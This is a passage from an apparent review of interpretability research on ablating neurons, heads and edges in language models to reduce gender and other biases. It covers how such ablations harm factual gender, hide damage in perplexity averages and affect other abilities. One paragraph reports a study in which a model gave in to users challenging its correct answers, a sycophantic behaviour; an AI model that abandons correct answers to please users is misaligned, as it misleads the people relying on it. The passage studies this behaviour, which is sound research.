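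The rise of the neutral option in Llama is also weaker evidence of neutral language than it appears. Many of the gender prompts have subjects such as "the nurturing person", so a damaged model could produce "person" just by repeating a word from the prompt. Of the 41 pronoun templates, 20 end in "isn't" or "doesn't", after which "they" is ungrammatical. Separate results for "they" and "person", and for each template, would show how much of the increase came from sensible neutral answers.

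The replacement value also affected which outputs gained probability. When Veloso and Schütze set the same 50 neurons in Llama to their means instead of zero, the neutral option reached only 7.33% on stereotypical prompts, and the opposite gender rose from 28.90% to 31.16%. Most of the large shift towards neutral words therefore depended on zeroing. In Olmo, by contrast, mean ablation lowered the expected word further than zeroing did, to 49.77%, and the neutral option rose to 17.47%. A possible reason is that zero and mean ablation have different strengths on different prompts, as Ahmad and colleagues found.

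### Probability outside the three options

The shares that Veloso and Schütze report for the three options always add up to 100, so they don't show any probability that moves to the rest of the vocabulary. The average gap they report between the feminine and the masculine word allows a rough estimate. For the intact Llama on factual prompts, this gap is 43.77 points. A gap calculated from the shares would be at least 91.49 − 7.17 = 84.32 points, so the reported gap must use raw probabilities. Dividing 43.77 by 84.32 suggests that the three options together had about 52% of the probability. With 50 neurons removed, the reported gap was 18.03 and the difference in shares was 67.48, which suggests about 27%. Roughly half of the probability that the three options had held seems to have gone to other words.

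This estimate assumes that the total doesn't vary much with the shares from prompt to prompt, so it could be some way off. It still affects how to read the table. On factual prompts, the opposite-gender word's share rose from 7.17% to 12.38%, but if the total fell by half, that word's actual probability hardly changed, and its share rose mainly because the right answer became less likely.

To see what replaced the pronouns, Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five neurons in Olmo, collected the ten most likely tokens for each stereotypical pronoun prompt and counted the tokens' parts of speech.

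| Part of speech | Places before | Places after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 308 | 130 | −178 |
| Verbs in their base form | 232 | 344 | +112 |
| Adverbs | 44 | 80 | +36 |
| Adjectives | 35 | 48 | +13 |
| Verbs ending in "-ing" | 3 | 16 | +13 |
| Determiners | 75 | 81 | +6 |
| Possessive pronouns | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| All others | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Personal pronouns lost 178 places on these lists, and verbs in their base form took 112 of them. Few of these verbs could have been good continuations, since a sentence like "The nurse is nice, isn't" needs a pronoun. Ablating five neurons was therefore enough to disrupt the model's prediction of what kind of word comes next. The table counts places on the lists, not probabilities, so it may understate or overstate how much probability moved. For example, a pronoun that dropped from second place to tenth would still count once,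 while one that dropped from tenth to eleventh would disappear.

### Damage to factual gender

Factual prompts have a right answer, so preferring any other word is an error. The intact Llama model preferred the right word on all of the factual test prompts, apparently 182. After 50 neurons were removed, it preferred the right word on 163, the wrong gender on 10 and the neutral option on 9. In Olmo, the number of right answers fell from 180 to 170.

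This damage is larger than the effect on stereotypes when measured by the ratio of the expected word's share to the opposite word's. In Llama, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual prompts, so the preference for the right gender halved, but it fell only from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotypical prompts. Olmo was similar, with a fall from 11.3 to 6.1 on factual prompts and from 2.4 to 1.8 on stereotypical ones. The damage looks smaller than the effect on stereotypes in percentage points. In Llama, the expected word lost 11.6 points on factual prompts and 20.6 on stereotypical ones.

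By this measure, ablating neurons chosen for their role in stereotypes weakened the model's preference for the factually correct gender more than its preference for the stereotypical one. The averages probably exaggerate the difference, because the intact Llama model already preferred the gender opposite to the stereotype on 17 of the 80 stereotypical prompts. An ablation that weakened gender preferences everywhere would shift the model towards the stereotype on those prompts and away from it on the others, so the two shifts would partly cancel in the average. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that the ablation left factual gender intact.

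Removing more neurons from Olmo made the trade-off worse. When the number removed rose from 10 to 50, the expected word's share stayed at 56.3% on stereotypical prompts but fell from 85.52% to 82.80% on factual prompts. Mean ablation of 50 neurons did far more damage, lowering Olmo's factual share from 90.07% to 57.53%, and the model gave the right word the higher probability on only 133 of the 182 prompts.

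Veloso and Schütze tried to reduce stereotypes in Llama without harming factual gender by ablating only those stereotype neurons that did not rank highly for any other type of prompt. Removing 50 of them did not harm factual gender, where the expected word's share rose slightly, from 91.50% to 91.78%. But it did not reduce the stereotype either, as the expected word's share there rose from 67.67% to 67.96%. The neurons with a measurable influence on the stereotype were those that also ranked highly for other types of prompt.

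They found the same overlap among edges. In Llama, they looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each type of prompt. The set found for pronouns after stereotypical subjects had a faithfulness of 0.87 when tested on pronouns after factually gendered nouns, almost the same as the 0.88 of the set found for those nouns. The model seems to use many of the same edges for "nurse", which is stereotypically female, as for "sister", which is female by definition. The high score shows only that the stereotypical set is sufficient for factual gender, so parts of that set might still be specific to stereotypes.

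### What other benchmarks detect

Veloso and Schütze also ran the ablated models on two established tests. One of them, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each sentence. They used 104 of its gender examples and again reported shares that add up to 100%. When they zeroed 50 neurons in Llama, the share of the stereotypical completion fell from 65.26% to 62.60%, that of the anti-stereotypical one rose from 26.27% to 27.60%, and that of the unrelated one rose from 8.48% to 9.80%. None of these changes was statistically significant. In Olmo, the stereotypical share showed a statistically significant drop from 65.55% to 61.42%, and the other two rose slightly.

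The Olmo ablation made the model worse at choosing between "he" and "she" after "sister". StereoSet does not measure this because none of its questions has a factually correct gender, so on StereoSet alone the ablation would look like a modest success with almost no side effects.

DiFair can detect this because it has two sets of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, one with no clues to gender and one with clear clues. It measures the gap in probability between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. Ideally, debiasing would close the gap on neutral sentences and leave it unchanged on gender-specific ones.

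| Model | Neurons zeroed | Gap on neutral sentences | Gap on gender-specific sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6.48 | 45.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 2.23 | 15.30 |
| Olmo-7B | 0 | 9.63 | 48.26 |
| Olmo-7B | 50 | 4.78 | 26.74 |

In Llama, the gaps on neutral and gender-specific sentences both shrank by two thirds. In Olmo, they shrank by 50% and 45% respectively. The ablation was therefore hardly selective. The test is small, with 63 neutral and 49 gender-specific sentences. Some of the shrinkage may also come from both words losing probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which narrows the gap between their raw probabilities even if the preference for one gender is no weaker.

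### A flipped pronoun and a wrong bracket

A narrower ablation makes it easier to work out what the removed part contributed. In the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues, a single piece of the last layer's attention output makes the largest direct contribution to predicting "her" after "The princess lost". Removing it made "his" the top prediction.

With the piece removed, the model predicted "his" instead of "her", so the piece must have favoured "her" over "his". If it had supported all pronouns equally, "her" would have stayed ahead of "his", though a word such as "the" might have overtaken both. The model still predicted a possessive pronoun because the path that promotes pronouns after the verb "lost" was still in place.

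The flip could have happened even if removing the piece did not specifically favour "his". If "his" was already the second most likely word, it would take first place as soon as "her" fell far enough. To distinguish the two possibilities, an experimenter needs the probability of "his" before and after the ablation, from which R follows directly.

Bushnaq and colleagues do report enough figures to make this calculation for closing brackets. After "< u , v", the intact model predicts a closing angle bracket. They removed the parts of the attention output in layer 2, the third of the model's four layers, that matter for this prediction. The angle bracket's probability fell to 0.02. If the other tokens gained the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, each would become 2.16 times as likely.

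| Token | Before | After | Proportional baseline | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ) | 0.079 | 0.279 | 0.171 | 1.6 |
| ] | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 2.3 |
| ); | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.009 | about 6 |
| All other tokens | 0.355 | 0.574 | 0.768 | 0.75 |

The three delimiters together gained 0.308 in probability, or 58% of what the angle bracket lost. Before ablation they held only 22% of the probability not on the angle bracket, so they gained more than a proportional share. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the ablated model still predicts some kind of closing bracket but has lost information about which kind.

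Removing the corresponding pieces one layer earlier gave a different result. The angle bracket's probability fell to about the same level, 0.015, but the most likely token was now an end-of-text marker, at only 0.056. The round bracket was therefore at 0.056 or less, below its original 0.079 and far below the 0.17 that proportional redistribution would have given it. These pieces seem to have carried the information that a bracket was open at all. Because the two ablations had nearly the same effect on the angle bracket, measuring only that token would not have shown that they removed different things.

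These inferences are limited because later components respond to an ablation, so a replacement output may gain probability from their response as well as from the loss of the ablated component. The round bracket, for example, may have gained probability partly because later layers received weaker evidence for an angle bracket and promoted other closing brackets instead. The replacements therefore show what the model can no longer determine without the component, which may be more than the component's own output contained.

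### Is the male pronoun a default?

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that their model defaults to the male pronoun. Part of their evidence is that the six pieces that suffice to produce "his" after "prince" also produce "his" after "princess". They add that the pieces carrying gender on the prince prompt are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

The test with six pieces is limited evidence that male pronouns are the default, because an optimiser had selected those pieces to produce "his". The reduced model also lacked the piece that carries femaleness from "princess", so it had little means of predicting "her", whatever the intact model's default. A fairer test would also remove the gender pieces from the intact model on the prince prompt. If male pronouns are the default, "his" should remain the top prediction. If "her" overtakes it, each set of pieces supports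 its own gender.

Raw probabilities from GKnow offer some independent support. Llama gives "he" an average probability of 55.1% after subjects with a male stereotype, but gives "she" only 14.6% after subjects with a female stereotype. Olmo gives 36.0% and 8.6%. When the subject is a first name, the difference disappears, with Llama giving 76.8% for "he" and 78.5% for "she". The models apparently need a stronger clue to predict "she" than to predict "he". However, some of the difference could come from the choice of occupations, because the male list, which includes roofers and bricklayers, may be more strongly stereotyped than the female list, which includes vets and therapists.

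Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia. They split each prediction into the part that came from particular words and the part that came from the network's fixed bias terms. The network preferred "he" unless it had enough evidence of a female referent, and the gender information in the words mattered mainly for feminine nouns. In a related result, *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to accept that a "person" is a man, but treat it as undecided whether the person is a woman.

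An intact model's default does not determine which outputs replace the target after an ablation. In the rewriting tests of You and colleagues, ablating the components chosen by one of the older selection methods made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replace feminine words with masculine ones when the target was feminine. When the target was masculine, masculine words fell by 2.37 points and feminine words rose by 1.87, which a one-way male default would not predict. On their smaller dataset, the substitution went only one way. Masculine words gained 2.45 points when feminine words fell, but feminine words did not gain when masculine words fell. In Qwen2.5-7B, feminine words were mostly replaced by neutral ones, which gained 2.14 points, while masculine words fell by 0.09.

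These rewrites are an imperfect test of a default because about two thirds of them start from a sentence that is already masculine or feminine. If the ablation stops the model from following the instruction, the model may copy the original wording, so a masculine word in a failed feminine rewrite could come from the input.

The output that replaces the target may also differ between models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which examines how language models handle a wide range of pronouns, found that models often replaced unfamiliar pronouns with "he" or "she". Some models, including GPT-4, used "they" moderately often, and older and smaller models often left the pronoun out.

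The male default is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about what some English-language models do when a prompt contains little information about gender, but it does not reliably predict what replaces "she" after an ablation. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 neurons in Llama, both gendered words lost probability to the neutral option, which a male default would not predict. Such a default can determine the replacement only if the ablation removes the information about gender but leaves intact whatever makes the model predict a gendered pronoun.

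## The cost in perplexity and in other abilities

Perplexity is the most common measure of the damage an ablation does outside the target behaviour. Experimenters run the intact and ablated models on the same ordinary text, often Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, and compare the average loss per token. A loss increase of ΔL nats multiplies perplexity by exp(ΔL), so an increase of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1% and an increase of 0.7 nats roughly doubles it.

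Side effects have to be measured with the same ablation that changed the target behaviour, which can be hard to arrange. On "The nurse said that", an experimenter can override a head's output at the word "nurse" alone, or replace it with the head's output from the "man" prompt. Ordinary text has no such word to single out and no partner prompt, so to measure perplexity the experimenter first has to turn the intervention into a rule that works at every position. For example, the rule could replace the head's output with a constant, but an unsuitable constant does damage of its own.

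### What an average over tokens hides

If an ablation raises the loss by d nats on a fraction f of the tokens and leaves the others alone, then

PPL(ablated) / PPL(intact) = exp(f · d)

Very different kinds of damage can raise the mean loss by 0.01 nats, a seemingly harmless change that would take perplexity from 23.69 to 23.93.

| Share of tokens affected | Added loss on each | Probability of the right word, relative to before |
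|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005% |

In the third row, for example, the affected tokens could be the pronouns that refer back to words such as "woman" and "sister". Small gains on other tokens can cancel out even the 1% rise in perplexity. If the other 99.5% of tokens each became 0.01 nats easier to predict, perplexity would not change. Such gains do occur, since one of the toxicity masks described earlier slightly lowered the loss on ordinary text.

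Comparing the intact and ablated models token by token on the same text makes small changes in loss easier to detect. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats. Testing the intact model on one sample of 10,000 tokens and the ablated model on another gives a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference, four times the effect in question. If both models are tested on the same 10,000 tokens, most of the differences are zero, and the standard error falls to about 0.0014. (Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true errors are somewhat larger.) The experimenter can then sort the tokens by how much their loss rose and read the worst cases, which often shows what the model has lost.

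Loss also misses some changes because it depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. In "The nurse said that the", the word after "that" is "the", so loss barely changes if ablation shifts probability from "she" to "he" at that point. KL divergence from the original model detects the shift, and because it cannot be negative, improvements in one place never offset damage in another. Averaging KL over all text still dilutes local damage, as perplexity does.

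### Damage near the target and damage elsewhere

One remedy is to average the KL divergence separately over the text around the target behaviour and over all other text. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for an edit that rewrote a component of their small model rather than ablating it, but the same two measures work for an ablation.

The researchers wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". This is difficult because colons usually aren't part of emoticons, and the model must not predict "o" after those. They found a rank-one piece of the third layer's MLP weights that is active on the first character of an emoticon but little or not at all on the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction it detects and replaced the direction it writes with the one that promotes "o", at an adjustable strength.

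Their local measure was the average KL divergence on the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each emoticon's first character. Their global measure was the average on tokens, taken from the whole dataset, for which the piece was not important. For comparison, they trained the model to make the same change with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to a weight matrix. The training rewarded the model for predicting "o" in the right place and penalised any change to its predictions on the surrounding tokens.

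With ten training examples, LoRA did less local damage than the manual edit but did no better on the global measure. With 947 examples, it did better on both. A researcher who measured only the damage near the emoticons would have preferred the ten-example version to the manual edit and missed its effects on text unlike its training examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal with nothing else. Pronouns are a less favourable case. For an ablation aimed at "nurse", the local text would be the sentences around stereotyped occupations, and the global text would be everything else. Sentences about women and sisters would be a small minority of the global text, so they need a separate average.

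### Components that the model needs everywhere

Ablating some sets harms the model broadly, whatever their size, because they include a component the model needs on nearly all text. Bushnaq and colleagues found one such component while studying how their model predicts a closing angle bracket. Three pieces of the last layer's attention output seemed to matter for the prediction. Removing two of them lowered the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. They call the third a "bias" piece, meaning a constant offset. They think it does nothing sophisticated, and that the prediction fails without it because it sets the typical size of the activations that many later components receive.

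Someone who removed all three pieces at once might conclude that the last layer's attention is essential for closing brackets, even though most of the damage came from a piece with no particular connection to brackets. The same mistake could happen with pronouns if such a piece ranked among the top 50.

Removing even a single parameter can ruin a language model. Yu and colleagues identified such parameters, known as "super weights", and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) tested how general the effect is. Zeroing the super weights of OLMo-7B raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 9.59 to 42,024. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 passages, as one would expect if all text depended on them.

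The damage looked milder in task scores. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, OLMo-7B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the test takes the option the model rates least improbable as its answer, and the options can keep their order even when the model can no longer write properly. OLMo-1B's accuracy did fall almost to guessing, at 27.0%. A multiple-choice score can therefore hide general damage, as perplexity can hide local damage.

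When the researchers removed weights chosen by size alone from five other models, it had no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily a super weight. An experimenter therefore cannot avoid the problem just by leaving the largest weights out of the set.

Testing components one at a time can miss the damage caused by ablating them together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to 22,400 and reduced the model's score to zero on all seven benchmarks tested. Most of the critical neurons were in the matrices that write an MLP's output to the residual stream, where super weights are also found.

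In two smaller models, where the critical set had four neurons, the researchers zeroed every subset of that set. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons zeroed.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| 1 | 18.12–18.48 | 13.44–13.67 |
| 2 | 18.98–19.68 | 13.86–14.19 |
| 3 | 22.69–24.85 | 15.39–30.22 |
| 4 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

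In Llama-3.2-1B, the increases in loss from ablating each of the four neurons alone add up to 0.09 nats per token, while ablating all four together adds 11.4 nats. The jump at the fourth neuron is therefore not an artefact of perplexity's exponential scale. The model keeps working as long as any one of the four neurons is intact.

The best way to catch a wrongly included component is to measure perplexity at every set size and look for jumps. When one appears, the experimenter can restore the components one at a time. If restoring a single component removes nearly all of the increase in perplexity and preserves the change in the target behaviour, that component did not belong in the set.

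Perplexity has no upper limit, but increases beyond a certain point matter little to anyone trying to remove one behaviour, because the model is already useless. A model that guessed evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have reached that point, with a perplexity of about 256,000. After Qin and colleagues zeroed three neurons in Gemma-7B, its perplexity was 6 × 10²¹, or 50 nats per token, which means it gave nearly all of its probability to wrong tokens.

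The number of components removed is a poor predictor of the damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switched off whole pathways in models that combine ordinary attention with an alternative that needs less computation. Removing all ordinary attention from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 625, a much smaller rise than removing four neurons caused in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing Qwen's alternative pathway, linear attention, raised its perplexity to 268,337. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing ordinary attention raised perplexity only from 5.6 to 17.7, but the study found that attention was still important for practical tasks.

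### Losses in other abilities

A modest rise in perplexity doesn't show which abilities have suffered, so researchers also test some of them directly. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, did this for edges that contribute to gender or nationality bias. They ranked edges by attribution patching and replaced the top ones' values with values from an altered prompt. For gender, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" became a sentence about a broadcaster, the occupation for which the models' predictions were most neutral. For nationality, "Afghan people are so" became "Emirati people are so". They altered 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2.

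The researchers then tested two unrelated abilities: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and recognising the names of people, places and organisations. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in bias, acceptability judgements and name recognition, in that order. Each kind of bias has two rows because they used two sentence patterns.

| Edges chosen for | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
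|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, first pattern | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / 0.0 |
| Nationality, second pattern | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gender, first pattern | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| Gender, second pattern | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

In GPT-2 small, reducing gender bias by about a fifth had very small side effects, while reducing nationality bias by about a third lowered the model's performance on grammatical acceptability by roughly a fifth. In GPT-2 Large, ablating one set of gender edges lowered performance on acceptability judgements by 10% but bias by only 1.2%, and ablating one set of nationality edges made the bias worse. In Llama-2, ablating the gender edges had the larger side effects. These results don't suggest that a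 given reduction in bias always has side effects of the same size.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the bias edges overlap with edges the model uses for the other tasks. Some of the losses could also come from general disruption to the model, and altering 400 random edges would show how much. The same disruption could explain some of the apparent reduction in bias. They measured gender bias as the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next words. That total falls whenever probability moves from male words to other words, even if the model still gives male words more probability than female ones.

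A harder problem arises when the unwanted behaviour and a useful one depend on the same components. Liu and colleagues found a clear case in Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 147,000 MLP neurons. They asked the model 30 factual questions that it could answer, then challenged each correct answer and suggested a wrong one. The intact model gave in on 36.7% of the questions, or 11 of the 30. With 20 neurons ablated, it never gave in. (Zero out of 30 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 10%.)

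They also tested the model on 200 prompts that contained a common misconception. The intact model corrected 51.5% of these, but with ten neurons ablated it corrected none. The researchers attribute both results to a single mechanism that makes the model doubt whatever statement it has just read or made. This doubt leads the model to correct falsehoods in the user's question, but also to back down from right answers it has just given. An experimenter who had tested only the 30 challenged answers would have reported that the ablation eliminated sycophancy and missed this side effect.

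Doubling the output of the ten neurons had the opposite effect, raising the rate of correction from 52% to 88%. If one mechanism underlies both behaviours, doubling the output should also make the model give in more often when a user challenges a right answer. Multiplying the output by five made the text less coherent.

Reading an ablated model's output can change how we interpret its score. With ten neurons ablated, the model agreed that London is the capital of France, then immediately added that London is in the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. A test based on the first word would mark this answer wrong, while a test that searched for "Paris" would mark it right. The ablation had evidently damaged how the model begins a correction more than its knowledge of the facts.

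Generated text can also reveal damage that improves a bias score. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of switching off neurons linked to bias in a conversation. Permanently zeroing them gave the largest immediate reduction in bias, but the replies became shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even when the user's message had nothing to do with any social group. Short, vague replies leave little room for bias. In another test, keeping a fixed set of neurons switched off throughout a conversation reduced bias in the first few turns, but the model later refused more requests and drifted off the subject, which single prompts like "The nurse said that" would not reveal.

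### The cost of retraining as a yardstick

Whether a 5% rise in perplexity is large depends partly on how much other ways of reducing the same bias would harm the model. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) tested one alternative on GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. They used three methods, including a ranking by indirect effect and a learned mask, to find the attention heads responsible for gendered pronouns. They then retrained those heads, rather than ablating them, on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

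For the three bias tests, the table shows the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, with 0.5 meaning no preference. For gender agreement, it shows the share in which the model prefers the correct form of words like "herself". The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Part retrained | Perplexity | Gender agreement | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
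| None | 23.69 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 10 heads from the learned mask | 27.84 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 10 heads with the largest indirect effects | 27.62 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 10 random heads | 27.72 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Attention in the last four layers | 26.67 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Retraining ten heads raised perplexity by about 17%, or 0.16 nats per token, and retraining the whole model raised it by 44%. The increase was the same for selected and random heads, which suggests that most of it came from training on sentences unlike the Wikipedia articles in the perplexity test. Only retraining the selected heads improved the score on CrowS-Pairs, a broad test of gender stereotypes, lowering it by 0.02 or 0.03.

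The selected heads did less well on the other tests. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations, the random heads did slightly better than the selected ones. Retraining all the attention in the last four layers did better than either and raised perplexity less. Chintam and colleagues think the tests may capture different kinds of gender bias, and that different components may be responsible for each.

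All of these improvements are small, so 17% is an easy figure for an ablation to beat. The mask that removed 12 edges to reduce toxicity raised perplexity by less than 2%, although that was a different behaviour. Retraining had one clear advantage over zeroing gender neurons, which damages factual gender. Gender agreement stayed within 0.02 of its original value in every retrained version of GPT-2.

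### Comparing two sets at equal cost

Researchers often compare two methods of choosing components by ablating the same number with each. This can favour the wrong method, because a set may change the target behaviour more only because it damages the model more overall. It is fairer to ablate sets of several sizes with each method, plot the change in the target behaviour against a side effect such as the increase in perplexity, and compare the two curves at the same level of that side effect. The table gives invented figures for two methods of reducing the logit difference between "she" and "he".

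| Components ablated | Method A: fall in logit difference | Method A: added loss | Method B: fall in logit difference | Method B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.30 |

Method B has the larger effect at every set size. But at an added loss of 0.10 nats, method A lowers the logit difference by 1.4 and method B by 1.3. Method A ablates twice as many components as method B at that loss, which matters if the goal is a short explanation of the behaviour rather than its removal.

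By the same reasoning, a stricter control is a random set large enough to do as much overall damage as the chosen set. Fifty random neurons usually do little damage, so a chosen set of 50 easily has a larger effect on the target behaviour. Matching the damage better tests whether the chosen components are related to that behaviour. In the retraining experiments of Chintam and colleagues, the random heads happened to meet this standard, since they did almost exactly as much damage as the selected ones.

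*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) plots a curve of this kind for gender bias, with bias on WinoBias against the loss on WikiText-2 as the number of altered heads grows to 20. It compares zeroing whole heads with ROBIN, which removes only part of each head's output. The different methods ranked much the same heads at the top, so the differences in loss come mainly from how the heads were altered. In GPT-2, altering 20 heads with ROBIN kept the loss within a few points of the intact model's, whereas zeroing raised it by 35%. For a model with a perplexity of about 24, a 35% rise in the loss would triple the perplexity. The paper also mentions an increase of up to eight times for zeroing in GPT-2, so the exact figure is uncertain, but ROBIN did much less damage than zeroing by either figure.

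With 20 heads altered in DistilBERT, a smaller model, a rival method left a smaller bias gap than ROBIN (2.15 against 2.51) but raised the loss more (by 25.16 points against 14.48). This single comparison doesn't show which method is better. That would require knowing how much bias the rival leaves when it alters fewer heads and raises the loss by only 14.48 points. Across the models, much of the reduction in bias had already occurred at eight or ten heads, so stopping early may be the best choice for either method.

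The side effects of an ablation can be measured by accuracy on a specific task instead of perplexity. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablating sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B could reduce stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to tell which gender or race a first name suggests. They plotted the change in bias against the change in accuracy on names, measuring bias as the KL divergence between the model's answers and an even split between groups. A badly damaged model could look perfectly fair on this measure because random answers would also be evenly split, but a drop in accuracy on names would reveal the damage.

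For gender, ablating the features with the highest attribution scores on names lowered bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. For race, the same approach lowered bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. Ablating features chosen because their activity correlated with race in the profession task lowered accuracy by 14.5% and hardly reduced bias. Ablating only the features that both methods had selected preserved accuracy but could raise racial bias by more than 95%.

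The ranking of the two methods reversed for stereotypes about education. Shan and Mueller compared the model's answers with real statistics on the qualifications people in each profession hold. Ablating features with high attribution scores raised this bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every job, while ablating the correlated features lowered it by 30.7%. A curve for one kind of bias therefore does not show which method would reduce another kind with smaller side effects.

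The search for a set can also take side effects into account, as it does with a learned mask. *Attention Pruning* (2025) trains one small network to predict the bias that remains after removing a given set of heads and another to predict the perplexity, then uses both to search for sets that keep bias and perplexity low. Searching on bias alone found sets whose removal left little bias but high perplexity, and searching on perplexity alone did the reverse. Using both predictions reduced bias by up to 40% with little increase in perplexity.
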